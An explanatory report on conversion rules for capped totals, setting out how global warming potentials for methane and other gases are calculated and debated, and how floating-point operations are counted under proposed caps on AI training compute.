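# Common units for greenhouse gases and AI training: global warming potential and the counting of FLOP

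## Why a limit on unlike things needs a conversion rule

Some public policies limit a total whose parts are not alike. National climate targets usually combine carbon dioxide (CO2), methane, nitrous oxide and several fluorinated gases into one number, although a tonne of one gas can warm the planet many times more than a tonne of another. Some researchers now propose limiting how much arithmetic a developer may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Those arithmetic operations also differ. Some use long, precise numbers and others use very short ones, some multiply by zero and so add nothing, and different chips perform them at very different speeds.

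Before anyone can check such a total, someone has to choose a conversion rule, a set of weights that determines how much each kind counts. Climate policy mostly uses the global warming potential (GWP), which compares the warming influence of a kilogram of a gas with that of a kilogram of CO2. Limits on AI training count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers stored in a particular format.

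### A cap as a weighted sum

Suppose a company or a country produces amounts x₁, x₂ and so on of different things. A cap on the total then has the form

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≤ L

where L is the limit and each w is the weight of one thing. The weights do more than make the addition possible. A party that already sits at the limit can still have more of thing 2 if it gives up some of thing 1, so long as the two changes cancel: w₁Δx₁ + w₂Δx₂ = 0. One unit less of thing 1 therefore frees w₁/w₂ units of thing 2. This ratio is an exchange rate, and the party can trade at it without asking anyone's permission.

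Only the ratios between the weights matter. If a regulator doubles every weight and also doubles L, the cap permits exactly what it did before, so the regulator can fix one weight at 1. For greenhouse gases, that weight is CO2's. In the glossary *Annex I* (2022) from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, CO2 is the reference gas with a GWP of 1.

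A company that emits 1,000 tonnes of CO2 and 10 tonnes of methane a year has a total of 1,280 tonnes of CO2 equivalent if methane has a weight of 28, and 1,800 tonnes if the weight is 80. Both weights are in use, and they differ because they cover different periods. If the company stops a leak and emits one tonne less methane, it can emit 28 more tonnes of CO2 without raising its total at the lower weight, and 80 more at the higher one.

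At a carbon price of $50 per tonne of CO2, avoiding a tonne of methane is worth $1,400 if methane has a weight of 28 and $4,000 if it has a weight of 80. A repair that costs $2,500 per tonne of methane saved therefore loses money at the lower weight and makes money at the higher one. The regulator could adjust L when it changes the weight, so that the company starts exactly at its limit either way. The cap would then be equally strict at the start, but a tonne of methane would still count for a different amount of CO2, which would change which repairs are worth making.

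Counting unlike things without weights still uses a conversion rule, one in which every weight is 1. Setting a separate limit for each thing avoids the need for one. *Metrics for methane emissions*, a working paper by Moosmann and Herold (2023) from the German Oeko-Institut, reports that more than 150 countries have done this for methane in the Global Methane Pledge. They promise to cut methane emissions by 30% between 2020 and 2030. Because the pledge covers a single gas, it needs no weights, and no country can meet it by emitting less CO2.

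### Greenhouse gases and CO2-equivalents

Gases differ in two ways that affect their weights. One is how strongly a given amount of gas disturbs the balance between the energy that reaches the Earth and the energy that leaves it. Climate scientists call this disturbance radiative forcing, which roughly means "warming influence". The IPCC's *Annex VII* (2021) defines it as the change in the net downward flow of radiation, in watts per square metre, due to an outside cause such as added CO2.

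Gases also differ in how long they stay in the air. Methane has an atmospheric lifetime of about 12 years. CO2 has no single lifetime, because the ocean, plants and rocks take it up at very different speeds. The IPCC estimates that 15 to 40% of an emitted pulse remains in the air for more than 1,000 years. Kilogram for kilogram, methane has a stronger warming effect than CO2 but leaves the air much sooner.

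The GWP combines both properties into one number. It is the total warming influence of a kilogram of gas over a chosen period, the time horizon, divided by the same total for a kilogram of CO2. Methane's warming influence relative to CO2 shrinks as the period grows, so its weight is about 80 over 20 years (GWP20) and 28 over 100 years (GWP100).

A CO2-equivalent is the mass of a gas multiplied by its weighting factor. A CO2-equivalent target limits the sum of these products, and the country chooses the mix of gases within that limit. The sum commonly covers the gases listed in Annex A to the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997. The glossary entry *carbon dioxide equivalent* from IPBES, the United Nations-backed panel on biodiversity, defines total emissions this way, using 100-year weighting factors. Under the Paris Agreement, countries have agreed to report their totals in GWP100.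 To check a target, officials compile a national inventory of the country's emissions and the CO2 absorbed by its forests and other sinks, convert everything to CO2-equivalents, and compare the result with the target.

### Training compute

An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters, often many billions, which engineers arrange in a fixed structure. In training, a computer feeds the model data and gradually adjusts the parameters to improve its outputs. For a language model, the data are tokens, short pieces of text such as a word or part of one. Each token requires a long series of multiplications and additions. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper on how regulators should use training compute, Heim and Koessler (2024) define it as the total number of operations over the whole training process.

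FLOP is a total count of operations, and FLOP/s is a rate, operations per second. People often confuse the two. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP/s the car's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one chip running at that rate for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

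That figure assumes that the chip runs all week at its peak performance of 312 trillion FLOP per second. In practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. The share of peak performance that a developer gets is called the utilisation. At 50% utilisation, the same week yields about 9.4 × 10^19 FLOP, so anyone who infers training compute from the number of chips and days has to know or guess the utilisation.

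The peak also depends on the number format, which is how the computer stores each number. A floating-point number works like scientific notation: some of its binary digits, or bits, hold the significant figures and others fix the position of the point. FP64 has 64 bits and is common in scientific simulation. AI developers long used FP32, then moved much of their training to 16 bits. The 16-bit options are FP16 and BF16, which uses more of its bits for range and fewer for precision. Some developers now train partly in FP8 and have begun to try FP4. These formats are very coarse, since eight bits allow 256 different patterns and four bits only 16. INT8 is an integer format, with evenly spaced whole numbers, so arithmetic on it is not, strictly speaking, floating-point. Heim and Koessler therefore speak of "operations" in general.

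Computing with shorter numbers is faster but less precise. Nvidia's H100 can do roughly twice as many operations per second in FP8 (8-bit numbers) as in FP16 (16-bit numbers). A limit on total operations therefore needs a rule for how much an FP8 operation counts relative to an FP16 operation. If all operations count equally, a developer at the limit who gives up one FP16 operation can perform one more in FP8. If operations count in proportion to the bits they handle, the developer can perform two more. This is the same calculation as for methane and CO2, with a conversion ratio of 1 or 2 instead of 28 or 80.

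A rule-maker must also decide whether to give skipped arithmetic a weight of one or zero. An operation is sparse when some of the parameters are zero or switched off, so that the computer can skip part of the work. A dense model uses every parameter to process each token, but a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of parameters, called "experts". Such a model might have 400 billion parameters and use 20 billion for any one token. These active parameters largely determine how much arithmetic the token requires.

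### Caps and thresholds

A training-compute cap limits the number of operations that anyone may use to train a model. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the option of restraining AI development, describes a regime in which states prohibit all training runs above a set amount of compute. The regime follows *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that regards advanced AI as a danger to human survival. That draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would require approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would require neither. The draft estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the proposed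 limit.

Other proposals set different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists strict limits from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents the idea as a "Compute Pause Button". These are all plans, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

A climate target covers everything a country emits in a year, whereas the cap in the draft treaty covers a single training run, so the swapping happens within that run, when the developer chooses which kinds of operation to use. Scher and colleagues anticipated this. Their definition of FLOP takes either the equivalent number of FP16 operations or the actual number in the format used, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot bring its count below the actual number of operations by switching to shorter numbers.

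The draft supports its limit on total computation with a limit on the rate of computation. Outside monitored facilities, nobody may connect chips whose combined computing capacity exceeds that of 16 H100s. At a peak of 989 trillion FP16 operations per second each, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, or four years at half that rate. At peak, they could reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for having to seek approval, in about a week.

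The thresholds in existing law trigger duties, not prohibitions. Under the European Union's AI Act, for instance, a developer that passes the threshold has to notify the authorities and assess its model's risks, and may then continue. The proposals call their prohibitions "thresholds" as well (the 10^24 limit is the "Strict Threshold"). From here on, this report uses "cap" for a limit that forbids and "threshold" for a level that triggers duties.

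A conversion rule has to be more exact for a cap than for a first filter. Heim and Koessler want to use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer study, and they argue that a crude measure should be paired with cheap and reversible requirements. They are also not very concerned about the details of counting, since the compute in the largest training runs has been doubling roughly every six months. On that trend, a rule that undercounts by half delays the requirements for a developer by about six months. A cap is meant to stop that growth, so a developer whose operations are counted at half their number keeps a twofold advantage for as long as the cap lasts.

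### What a unit may stand for

People may choose a unit to represent an effect, a resource or something an inspector can measure. The GWP is meant to represent a gas's effect on the climate, but people still have to choose which effect to measure. The IPCC cautions that two emissions that are equivalent on one measure of climate change may not be equivalent on another, and that the choice of measure should depend on the policy's aim.

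AI regulators worry about harm, which is only indirectly linked to the number of operations used in training. More training compute tends to go with a lower loss, which is the model's error in prediction. A lower loss tends to go with greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to go with greater risk. Heim and Koessler describe this chain, note that each link is imperfect, and call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

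Counting operations works better as a measure of resources. The same authors estimate that in 2024 the computing for a training run cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and about $70 million for 10^26, although the price per operation keeps falling. Climate policy also uses resource units. For example, a tax per tonne of coal is a charge on the resource, regardless of how the coal affects the air.

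Inspectors also need a way to check that a limit is being met. Most of Germany's methane comes from farming, and the people who compile the inventory don't measure each animal's emissions. They work largely from the number of animals and an average emission for each. Data centres are easier to check, because the owner of the chips can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's data or the design of the model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) is a plan for slowing AI development by moving computing power away from research on new capabilities. Under the plan, companies would log their work in hours of use of GPUs, the most common type of AI chip. These GPU-hours are simple to record, but some chips do more computing in an hour than others, so the plan also needs weights for the different chips.

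These purposes can require different weights. On an H100, an FP8 operation occupies the chip for about half as long as an FP16 operation, so it should count about half as much when measuring resource use. If a model learns just as much from the FP8 operation, the two should count equally as causes of capability, but only training experiments can show whether it does. An inspector who has only a log of chip-hours cannot tell FP8 from FP16 operations, and would have to assign a weight to each hour instead of each operation.

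## How a global warming potential is calculated, and why the time horizon matters

The weights of 28 and 80 for methane come from one formula. It applies to one kilogram of each gas, released all at once, and runs to the time horizon H:

GWP(H) = ∫₀ᴴ A_m f_m(t) dt ÷ ∫₀ᴴ A_c f_c(t) dt

Here m stands for methane and c for CO2. The share of the kilogram still in the air after t years is f(t), and A is the radiative forcing that a kilogram causes while it is there. The calculation weights all years up to H equally and ignores later ones. With a horizon of 20 years, warming in year 19 counts as much as warming tomorrow, but warming in year 21 doesn't count.

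The GWP formula only goes as far as radiative forcing. The IPCC's *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of its Sixth Assessment Report (2021), describes a chain from emissions to forcing, temperature and then damage. People care more about the later steps, but estimating each one requires another model, which adds uncertainty. The global temperature-change potential (GTP) goes one step further than the GWP, to temperature.

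### How the two gases leave the air

Methane follows the curve f_m(t) = e^(−t/11.8). After 20 years, 18% of the kilogram is left, and after 100 years, about 0.02%. Most of it disappears by reacting with hydroxyl, a very reactive molecule in the air. An average methane molecule lasts about 9.1 years, but extra methane uses up some of the hydroxyl, so all methane lasts a little longer. To allow for this, the IPCC multiplies 9.1 by a feedback factor of 1.30, which gives the 11.8 years in the formula.

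CO2 has no single lifetime, so it needs a longer expression. Zieger (2025), in *Climate change metrics*, lists the curve that the IPCC uses, an average over many carbon-cycle models:

f_c(t) = 0.217 + 0.224 e^(−t/394) + 0.282 e^(−t/36.5) + 0.276 e^(−t/4.3)

In this formula, about 28% of the CO2 leaves the air on a time scale of 4 years, another 28% on a time scale of 37 years, and 22% on a time scale of nearly 400 years. The remaining 22% never leaves, though in reality rocks absorb it over hundreds of thousands of years. The formula gives 60% of the CO2 still in the air after 20 years, 41% after 100 and 28% after 500.

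### The sum for 20, 100 and 500 years

The integral of an exponential decay curve with time scale τ over H years is τ(1 − e^(−H/τ)). For methane over 20 years, that is 11.8 × (1 − 0.184) = 9.6 kilogram-years, so the kilogram has the same total effect as one that stays whole for 9.6 years and then vanishes. For CO2, the constant part contributes 0.217 × 20 = 4.3 and the three exponentials contribute 4.4, 4.3 and 1.2, for a total of 14.2 kilogram-years.

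The next step is to compare the strength of each gas. One extra molecule of methane per billion molecules of air adds 0.000389 watts per square metre, and one extra molecule of CO2 adds 0.0000133, so methane is 29 times as strong per molecule. A methane molecule is also lighter, so a kilogram of methane contains 2.74 times as many molecules as a kilogram of CO2. Methane is therefore 80 times as strong per kilogram.

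Methane also traps heat indirectly, because its breakdown produces ozone in the lower atmosphere and water vapour in the stratosphere. The IPCC adds 36% to methane's forcing for the ozone and 10.3% for the water vapour, which raises the ratio from 80 to 117 at every horizon.

| | 20 years | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methane, kilogram-years | 9.6 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| CO2, kilogram-years | 14.2 | 52.4 | 183.6 |
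| Methane ÷ CO2, times 117 | 79 | 26 | 7.5 |
| Published GWP | 81.2 | 27.9 | 7.95 |

Without ozone and water vapour, the third row would be 54, 18 and 5. The published values in the IPCC's table of gases are slightly higher than the third row because they also include the effect of warming on CO2 absorption. Land and sea absorb less CO2 as the climate warms, so a kilogram of methane leaves some extra CO2 in the air.

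Methane's total hardly grows after the first few decades because the gas has gone, while CO2's total keeps growing because that gas is still there. The growth in CO2's total, by which methane's is divided, is the only reason methane's weight falls from 28 over 100 years to 8 over 500 years.

A longer horizon doesn't lower the weight of every gas. Those that outlast much of the CO2 can gain:

| Gas | Lifetime in years | GWP20 | GWP100 | GWP500 |
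|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methane | 11.8 | 81.2 | 27.9 | 7.95 |
| HFC-134a, a refrigerant | 14 | 4,140 | 1,530 | 436 |
| Nitrous oxide | 109 | 273 | 273 | 130 |
| Sulphur hexafluoride | 1,000 | 18,200 | 24,300 | 29,000 |

A country that switches from a 100-year to a 20-year horizon therefore also changes the weights of the other gases relative to each other. A tonne of nitrous oxide counts as much as about 10 tonnes of methane over 100 years and about 3 tonnes over 20 years.

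The time horizon also affects comparisons between products. Zieger calculated emissions for a square metre of insulation that lasts 50 years, made of either polystyrene or straw bales. The straw absorbs CO2 as it grows but releases methane and nitrous oxide at the end of its life. Based on the same emissions data, straw comes out 14% better than polystyrene with GWP20, 29% better with GWP100 and 73% better with GWP500.

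### Fossil and non-fossil methane

When methane breaks down, most of its carbon becomes CO2. That carbon is new to the air if the methane came from a gas field, but if it came from a cow, plants had taken the carbon out of the air shortly before. The IPCC therefore publishes separate weights for fossil and non-fossil methane, which are 29.8 and 27.0 over 100 years. The 27.9 in the tables above leaves out this carbon so that users can account for it separately.

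The weights of fossil and non-fossil methane differ by 2.75 at any time horizon, because a kilogram of methane can turn into 44 ÷ 16 = 2.75 kilograms of CO2. The difference hardly matters at 20 years, when fossil methane has a weight of about 82.5 and non-fossil methane just under 80, but it matters a lot at 500 years, when the weights are around 8.

People compiling an inventory can easily count this carbon twice. Collins and Frame (2021), in *Emission metrics in WG I Physical Science Basis*, give an example in which a company extracts fuel containing 1,000 tonnes of carbon, burns 980 tonnes and leaks 20 tonnes as methane (26.7 tonnes of the gas). The company can count only the burnt carbon as CO2 and use the fossil weight for the leak (980 × 44/12 + 26.7 × 29.8), or count all 1,000 tonnes as CO2 and use the non-fossil weight (1,000 × 44/12 + 26.7 × 27.0). Both methods give about 4,388 tonnes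 of CO2 equivalent. If the company counted all the carbon as CO2 and also used the fossil weight, it would count the leaked carbon twice.

For this reason, the "non-fossil" weight also applies to some fossil methane. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Which methane GWP value do I use?* assigns 29.8 to methane from leaks and industrial processes, and 27.0 to unburnt methane from fuel combustion. Inventories usually count all the carbon in a burnt fuel as CO2, so they already include the CO2 that the unburnt methane later becomes. National inventories under the Paris Agreement use 28 for all methane.

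### How certain the value is

Collins and Frame give an uncertainty of ±11 for the 100-year value, so the weight of non-fossil methane could plausibly be from 16 to 38. Fuglestvedt (2014), in a presentation of the IPCC's previous assessment, put the uncertainty at ±40% for GWP100 and ±30% for GWP20, and attributed most of it to CO2 and to methane's indirect effects.

The share for water vapour, for instance, is 10.3% ± 10.3%. For CO2, Zieger lists decay curves from fifteen models. With every methane input held fixed, methane's 100-year weight is about 31 using the model in which CO2 leaves the atmosphere fastest over the first century, and about 21 using the one in which it leaves slowest. Both figures exclude the carbon-cycle effect.

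The gap between 81 and 28 is larger than the scientific uncertainty in either number. It comes from the choice of time horizon, so research can narrow these ranges but not the gap.

### Revisions since 1990

The IPCC has recalculated GWPs in each of its assessments, and Zieger's collection of the inputs shows what changed. Strength here means the forcing from one extra molecule per billion molecules of air, measured in hundred-thousandths of a watt per square metre and excluding methane's indirect effects.

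| Assessment | CO2 strength | Methane strength | Methane lifetime in years | Methane GWP100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1990) | 1.78 | 37 | 10 | 21 |
| Second (1995) | 1.75 | 37 | 12 | 21 |
| Third (2001) | 1.55 | 37 | 12 | 23 |
| Fourth (2007) | 1.40 | 34 | 12 | 25 |
| Fifth (2013) | 1.37 | 36.3 | 12.4 | 28–30 |
| Sixth (2021) | 1.33 | 38.9 | 11.8 | 27–29.8 |

Methane's global warming potential rose by about a third between 1990 and 2021, although methane itself is hardly stronger than scientists thought in 1990. The main change was in the divisor, the strength of CO2, which fell by a quarter. It fell partly because each extra molecule of CO2 traps less heat when the air already contains more of it, and partly because the calculations improved. This change would by itself raise methane's value from 21 to 28. The other revisions largely cancelled out.

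Large changes also cancelled out between the Fifth and Sixth Assessments, leaving methane's value nearly the same. Collins and Frame start from 28.5 and apply the changes one at a time. Newer gas concentrations raise the value to 29.5. A better calculation of how methane absorbs radiation raises it to 35.2, and allowing for how the lower atmosphere adjusts reduces it to 30.4. New estimates of the chemistry lower it to 27.7, and the shorter lifetime lowers it to 26.4. Finally, accounting for the weakening of carbon sinks raises it to 27.9.

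The Fifth Assessment gave methane two values, 28 without the carbon-sink effect and 34 with it. The models behind the CO2 curve already included that effect, so leaving it out for methane treated the two gases differently. The IPCC now includes it for all gases. With the effect included, methane's value fell from 34 to 28 in eight years. Collins and Frame point out that all these changes lie within the stated uncertainty.

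### How 100 years became the standard

In 1990 the IPCC published GWPs for horizons of 20, 100 and 500 years. Governments chose the 100-year horizon for the Kyoto Protocol of 1997.

There are two accounts of why the 100-year horizon was chosen. Moosmann and Herold write that when the IPCC introduced the GWP, scientists still assumed that CO2 had a lifetime of 100 years. In *The scientific importance of GWP20 as a policy and communication tool*, Howarth and Jacobson (2026) say that negotiators took the middle of three values, partly because most climate projections ran to 2100, then about a century away. They add that the IPCC had not recommended this choice. Both accounts may be true. The assumption about CO2's lifetime no longer holds, since two-fifths of a pulse is still in the air after 100 years, and 2100 is now less than 75 years away.

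Until 2024, when reporting methane to the United Nations, developed countries used a 100-year GWP of 25, from the Fourth Assessment, and developing countries used 21, from the Second. So a million tonnes of methane appeared as 25 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent in one country's report and 21 million in another's. The Paris rulebook of 2018 requires every country to use GWP100 with the Fifth Assessment's values, including 28 for methane, from the end of 2024 at the latest. Countries may also report other metrics.

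The values in the rulebook are older than the newest science, and Moosmann and Herold explain why governments don't plan to update them before 2030. Most countries used the Fifth Assessment's values to set their 2030 targets. If the values changed partway through, a country's total would change even if its emissions didn't, so the total would no longer be a reliable measure of progress.

None of this history is a scientific reason for choosing 100 years, and the IPCC has never claimed to have one. Its Fifth Assessment, which Howarth and Jacobson quote, states that "there is no scientific argument for selecting 100 years compared with other choices". The assessment calls the choice of horizon a value judgement, because the choice depends on how much weight people give to effects at different times. Howarth and Jacobson use the quotation against GWP100, but it counts equally against their own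 claim that GWP20 is "scientifically correct", since the same reasoning applies to a 20-year horizon.

The time horizon affects how sectors rank as contributors to warming. The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report ranked them by how much one year of their emissions would warm the planet 20 and 100 years later. Energy and industry contribute most after 100 years, but livestock, other farming and landfills are among the largest contributors after 20 years because they emit so much methane.

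### The time horizon as a discount rate

In March 2026, climate scientists disagreed over New York's climate law, which uses GWP20. Hausfather (2026), in *Using a 20-year period for comparing methane to CO2 is a terrible idea*, argues that the 20-year horizon sacrifices future generations, and he supports this by translating the horizon into a discount rate.

A discount rate is the percentage by which a harm counts for less with each year of delay. Economists can estimate the damage that a tonne of methane and a tonne of CO2 do in each future year, discount it, and divide methane's total by CO2's. The resulting weight for methane rises with the discount rate, because a higher rate makes near-term harm count for relatively more. Hausfather reports that Sarofim and Giordano looked in 2018 for the rates that produce methane's GWP100 weight of 28 and its GWP20 weight of 80. They found that GWP100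 corresponds to a rate of about 3% a year, close to what governments use for long-term investments, and GWP20 to about 12%, far above almost any rate in public policy.

Hausfather writes that at a 12% discount rate, a harm 100 years from now would count for 2% of the same harm today, but that is the result of a rate of about 4%. At 12%, it would count for about 0.001%, which makes GWP20 look much worse than he says. Even at the 3% rate he prefers, it would count for only 5%, so someone who thinks that future people matter as much as present ones has reason to object to both horizons.

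The 3% and 12% discount rates depend on the model used to calculate them. Hausfather mentions a second study, by Mallapragada and Mignone (2019), which also found 3% for GWP100 but only "more than 7%" for GWP20. A rougher calculation from the decay curves above, which discounts the forcing itself and leaves out temperature and damage, gives about 1% for GWP100 and about 8% for GWP20. These rates are lower than 3% and 12% because estimates of damage usually grow over time, as the world warms and there is more wealth to lose, and offsetting that growth takes a higher discount rate. In all three calculations, GWP20 implies a rate several percentage points above that of GWP100.

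The translation assumes that damage rises smoothly with temperature. But someone who expects a disaster within 30 years could want to give methane a high weight without caring any less about the year 2150.

### What the swap does to temperature

Hausfather also used a simple climate model, FaIR, to compare a government cutting CO2 with one cutting methane. Each government cuts one billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year for 20 years. Cutting CO2 leaves the planet about 0.01°C cooler, and that cooling lasts. Cutting methane instead means eliminating 33.6 million tonnes of it a year if the government uses GWP100, or 12.1 million tonnes if it uses GWP20.

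| Cooling compared with cutting CO2 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Methane, counted with GWP100 | 3.6 times | 40% |
| Methane, counted with GWP20 | 1.3 times | 15% |

The lower row is the upper row divided by about 2.8, because avoiding a tonne of methane reduces warming by the same amount whichever weight is used. The higher weight lets the government claim the same credit for cutting about a third as much methane. Supporters of GWP20 want it to encourage methane cuts, and it does make them more attractive. But under a fixed cap, each tonne of methane avoided also permits 80 tonnes of CO2 instead of 28.

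If the cuts continue for longer than 20 years, the planet still ends up warmer than if the government had cut CO2, only later. This takes about 40 years if the government uses GWP20 and about 135 years if it uses GWP100.

This argument is strong where a government trades one gas against the other to meet a fixed total, but much weaker where the methane cuts come on top of the CO2 cuts.

### The case for 20 years

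In their April 2026 reply, Howarth and Jacobson defend GWP20 mainly because warming in the next few decades threatens people and ecosystems now. They cite IPCC estimates that methane has caused 0.5°C of warming since the 1800s and CO2 has caused 0.75°C, and say that GWP100 hides how large methane's share is. They write that if people stopped all methane emissions today, warming from the two gases would fall by 40% in less than 20 years.

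That is too fast. A 40% fall would mean undoing the entire 0.5°C, but by the decay curve 18% of the extra methane would still be in the air after 20 years, and the oceans would take longer than that to cool. Still, as Hausfather accepts, falling methane emissions cool the planet within decades, whereas cutting CO2 emissions only slows further warming. The historical shares are weaker evidence for a particular weight, because they reflect two centuries of emissions and a weight has to compare one more tonne of each gas from now on.

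Howarth and Jacobson also worry that warming in the near term might leave more CO2 in the air for good. Land and sea now absorb about half of the CO2 that people emit, and warming in the Arctic, drying in the Amazon and slower ocean circulation could reduce that share. The GWP already includes the gradual part of this effect, which is small and adds less than 2 to methane's weight at 20 years and about 1.5 at 100. The GWP does not include a threshold beyond which the forests or the permafrost release their carbon much faster.

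Whether such a threshold favours methane cuts depends on when the world would cross it. Hausfather expects the greatest danger at peak warming, which even in ambitious scenarios comes in the second half of the century. If the peak comes in 2070, only about 2% of the methane emitted today will still be in the air, compared with half of the CO2. He adds that many tipping points depend on how long the temperature stays high, so a brief cooling would not prevent them. But if a threshold lies in the 2030s, methane cuts are the best way to stay below it. Nobody can date these thresholds, so Howarth and Jacobson apply the precautionary principle and would slow warming as fast as possible. The same principle applied to the temperature in 2100 would favour CO2 cuts.

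A government that cares most about the next 20 years would also have reason to count soot and nitrogen oxides, which supporters of a 20-year rule don't usually propose. Moosmann and Herold point out that soot has a GWP20 of 3,200, compared with 900 over 100 years, and that nitrogen oxides from engines and power stations have a GWP20 of −108 worldwide, because on balance they cool the planet. The government would then have to record a cut in nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs, as an increase in emissions.

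### Separate targets, or two values side by side

Hausfather would prefer to set separate targets for CO2 and methane to avoid converting between them. Howarth and Jacobson agree that governments should report the gases separately, but they also insist on a common unit, and their example shows why someone might need one.

Using liquefied natural gas (LNG) instead of coal lowers CO2 emissions from 102.4 to 83.1 grams per megajoule of energy but raises methane emissions from 0.21 to 0.93 grams. Judging which fuel is worse for the climate requires a weight for methane relative to CO2. With GWP20, LNG emits 160 grams of CO2-equivalent per megajoule and coal emits 120, so LNG is a third worse. With a GWP100 of 29.8 for fossil methane, the totals are nearly equal, at 111 for LNG and 109 for coal. The two fuels break even at a weight of 26.8, well within the uncertainty of the 100-year value. With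 separate targets for CO2 and methane, a government would know how much of each it may emit in total, but a power company choosing between the fuels would still need a weight, or a price for each gas, which has the same effect.

An older proposal would keep the common unit and show both horizons. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Paper Proposes Two-Value Reporting Standard for Global Warming Potential* summarises a paper in *Science* by Ilissa Ocko and colleagues, who want every report to give GWP20 and GWP100 as a pair, the way doctors give two numbers for blood pressure. They argue that GWP100 alone understates near-term warming, while GWP20 alone overstates methane's long-term role. For the two fuels, the pair would be 160/111 for gas and 120/109 for coal, which is more informative than either number alone.

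The pair is useful as information, but Moosmann and Herold object to using it for compliance, because a government can't check one target, or run one carbon market, with two weights. They compare it to having two very different exchange rates for one currency, and they are right about a market with a single price.

A regulator could, however, set two limits and require a company to meet both. Suppose the company that emits 1,000 tonnes of CO2 and 10 tonnes of methane is limited to its present totals, which are 1,280 tonnes of CO2-equivalent with the 100-year weight of 28 and 1,800 with the 20-year weight of 80. To emit one more tonne of methane, it would have to cut 80 tonnes of CO2 to stay within the 20-year limit. If it emitted one tonne less, it could add only 28 tonnes of CO2 before reaching the 100-year limit. It could still swap one gas for the other, but only if the swap raised neither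 total. The draft treaty on AI training has a similar rule, since it takes the higher of two counts of FLOP, so in effect a developer must keep both below the limit.

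## What climate and economic simulations show about rival metrics

GWP20 and GWP100 cover different periods, but both measure accumulated radiative forcing. Researchers have also proposed conversion rules based on warming itself. They use climate models to test whether emissions that a rule treats as equal cause equal warming, and economic models to estimate how much more it costs to meet a temperature goal when governments use the rule to trade one gas against another.

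### GTP, a weight for a single date

The global temperature-change potential (GTP) compares how much warmer a kilogram of each gas leaves the planet at one date, H years after its release:

GTP(H) = ΔT_m(H) ÷ ΔT_c(H), with ΔT_m(H) = ∫₀ᴴ A_m f_m(t) R(H − t) dt

ΔT_c is the same integral for CO2. As in the GWP formula, A_m f_m(t) is the forcing from whatever is left of the methane after t years. The new factor, R(s), is the warming that remains s years after one unit of forcing has acted for a year. The IPCC's Fifth Assessment used this approximation:

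R(s) = (0.631 ÷ 8.4) e^(−s/8.4) + (0.429 ÷ 409.5) e^(−s/409.5)

The first part represents the land and upper ocean, which gain and lose heat within about a decade, and the second represents the deep ocean, which takes centuries. Combining both parts with the decay curves for the two gases gives methane a weight of about 63 after 20 years, 12 after 50 and 4 after 100.

Methane's GTP100 value is low because the metric counts only the warming in year 100. A kilogram of methane warms the planet most about ten years after its release, so GTP100 leaves out that peak. By year 100 the methane is gone, and almost all of the remaining warming comes from the slow, deep-ocean part of the formula. Without that part, methane's weight would be about 0.2.

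A single date makes more sense when a government has a temperature limit for a particular year. It can then set the horizon to the number of years left. This time-varying GTP gives methane little weight at first, because the gas will break down before the target year, and much more near the end. *How climate metrics affect global mitigation strategies and costs* (Harmsen, van den Berg and colleagues, 2016) uses a version with 2100 as the target year, and methane's weight rises from 0.8 in 2010 to 102 in 2100.

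### GWP* and two herds

GWP* is based on a difference between steady emissions of methane and CO2. A herd that emits 100 tonnes of methane every year eventually maintains about 1,180 tonnes in the air. By then, methane breaks down as fast as the herd emits it, so the amount stays level and the herd causes little further warming. A factory that emits CO2 at a steady rate adds to both the CO2 in the air and the warming for as long as it runs.

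GWP* therefore compares a year's methane emissions with those of 20 years earlier. Cain, Shine and colleagues (2021), in *Comment on ‘Unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics’*, give the formula for methane, with a GWP100 of 28:

E*(t) = 112 × E(t) − 105 × E(t − 20)

E is methane emissions in tonnes, and E* is the amount of CO2 that would have about the same effect on temperature. The factors are 4 × 28 and 3.75 × 28. Rearranged, the formula is 105 times the change in emissions over 20 years plus 7 times current emissions. The second term accounts for the slow warming that continues under steady emissions because the oceans take time to warm.

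The table applies both rules to three herds. The first has emitted 100 tonnes of methane a year for decades and still does. The second herd's emissions fall from 100 to 80 tonnes a year in year 1. The third herd is new in year 1 and emits 100 tonnes a year. The table's figures are in tonnes of CO2-equivalent per year.

| Herd | GWP100, every year | GWP*, years 1–20 | GWP*, from year 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
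| Steady at 100 | 2,800 | 700 | 700 |
| Cut from 100 to 80 | 2,240 | −1,540 | 560 |
| New, from 0 to 100 | 2,800 | 11,200 | 700 |

The steady herd and the new one have the same figure under GWP100, but under GWP* the new herd's figure is 16 times as large for its first 20 years. The smaller herd has a negative figure because the methane it keeps in the air falls from 1,180 to 944 tonnes. That lowers the temperature, as removing CO2 would, but the planet is still warmer than it would be without the herd.

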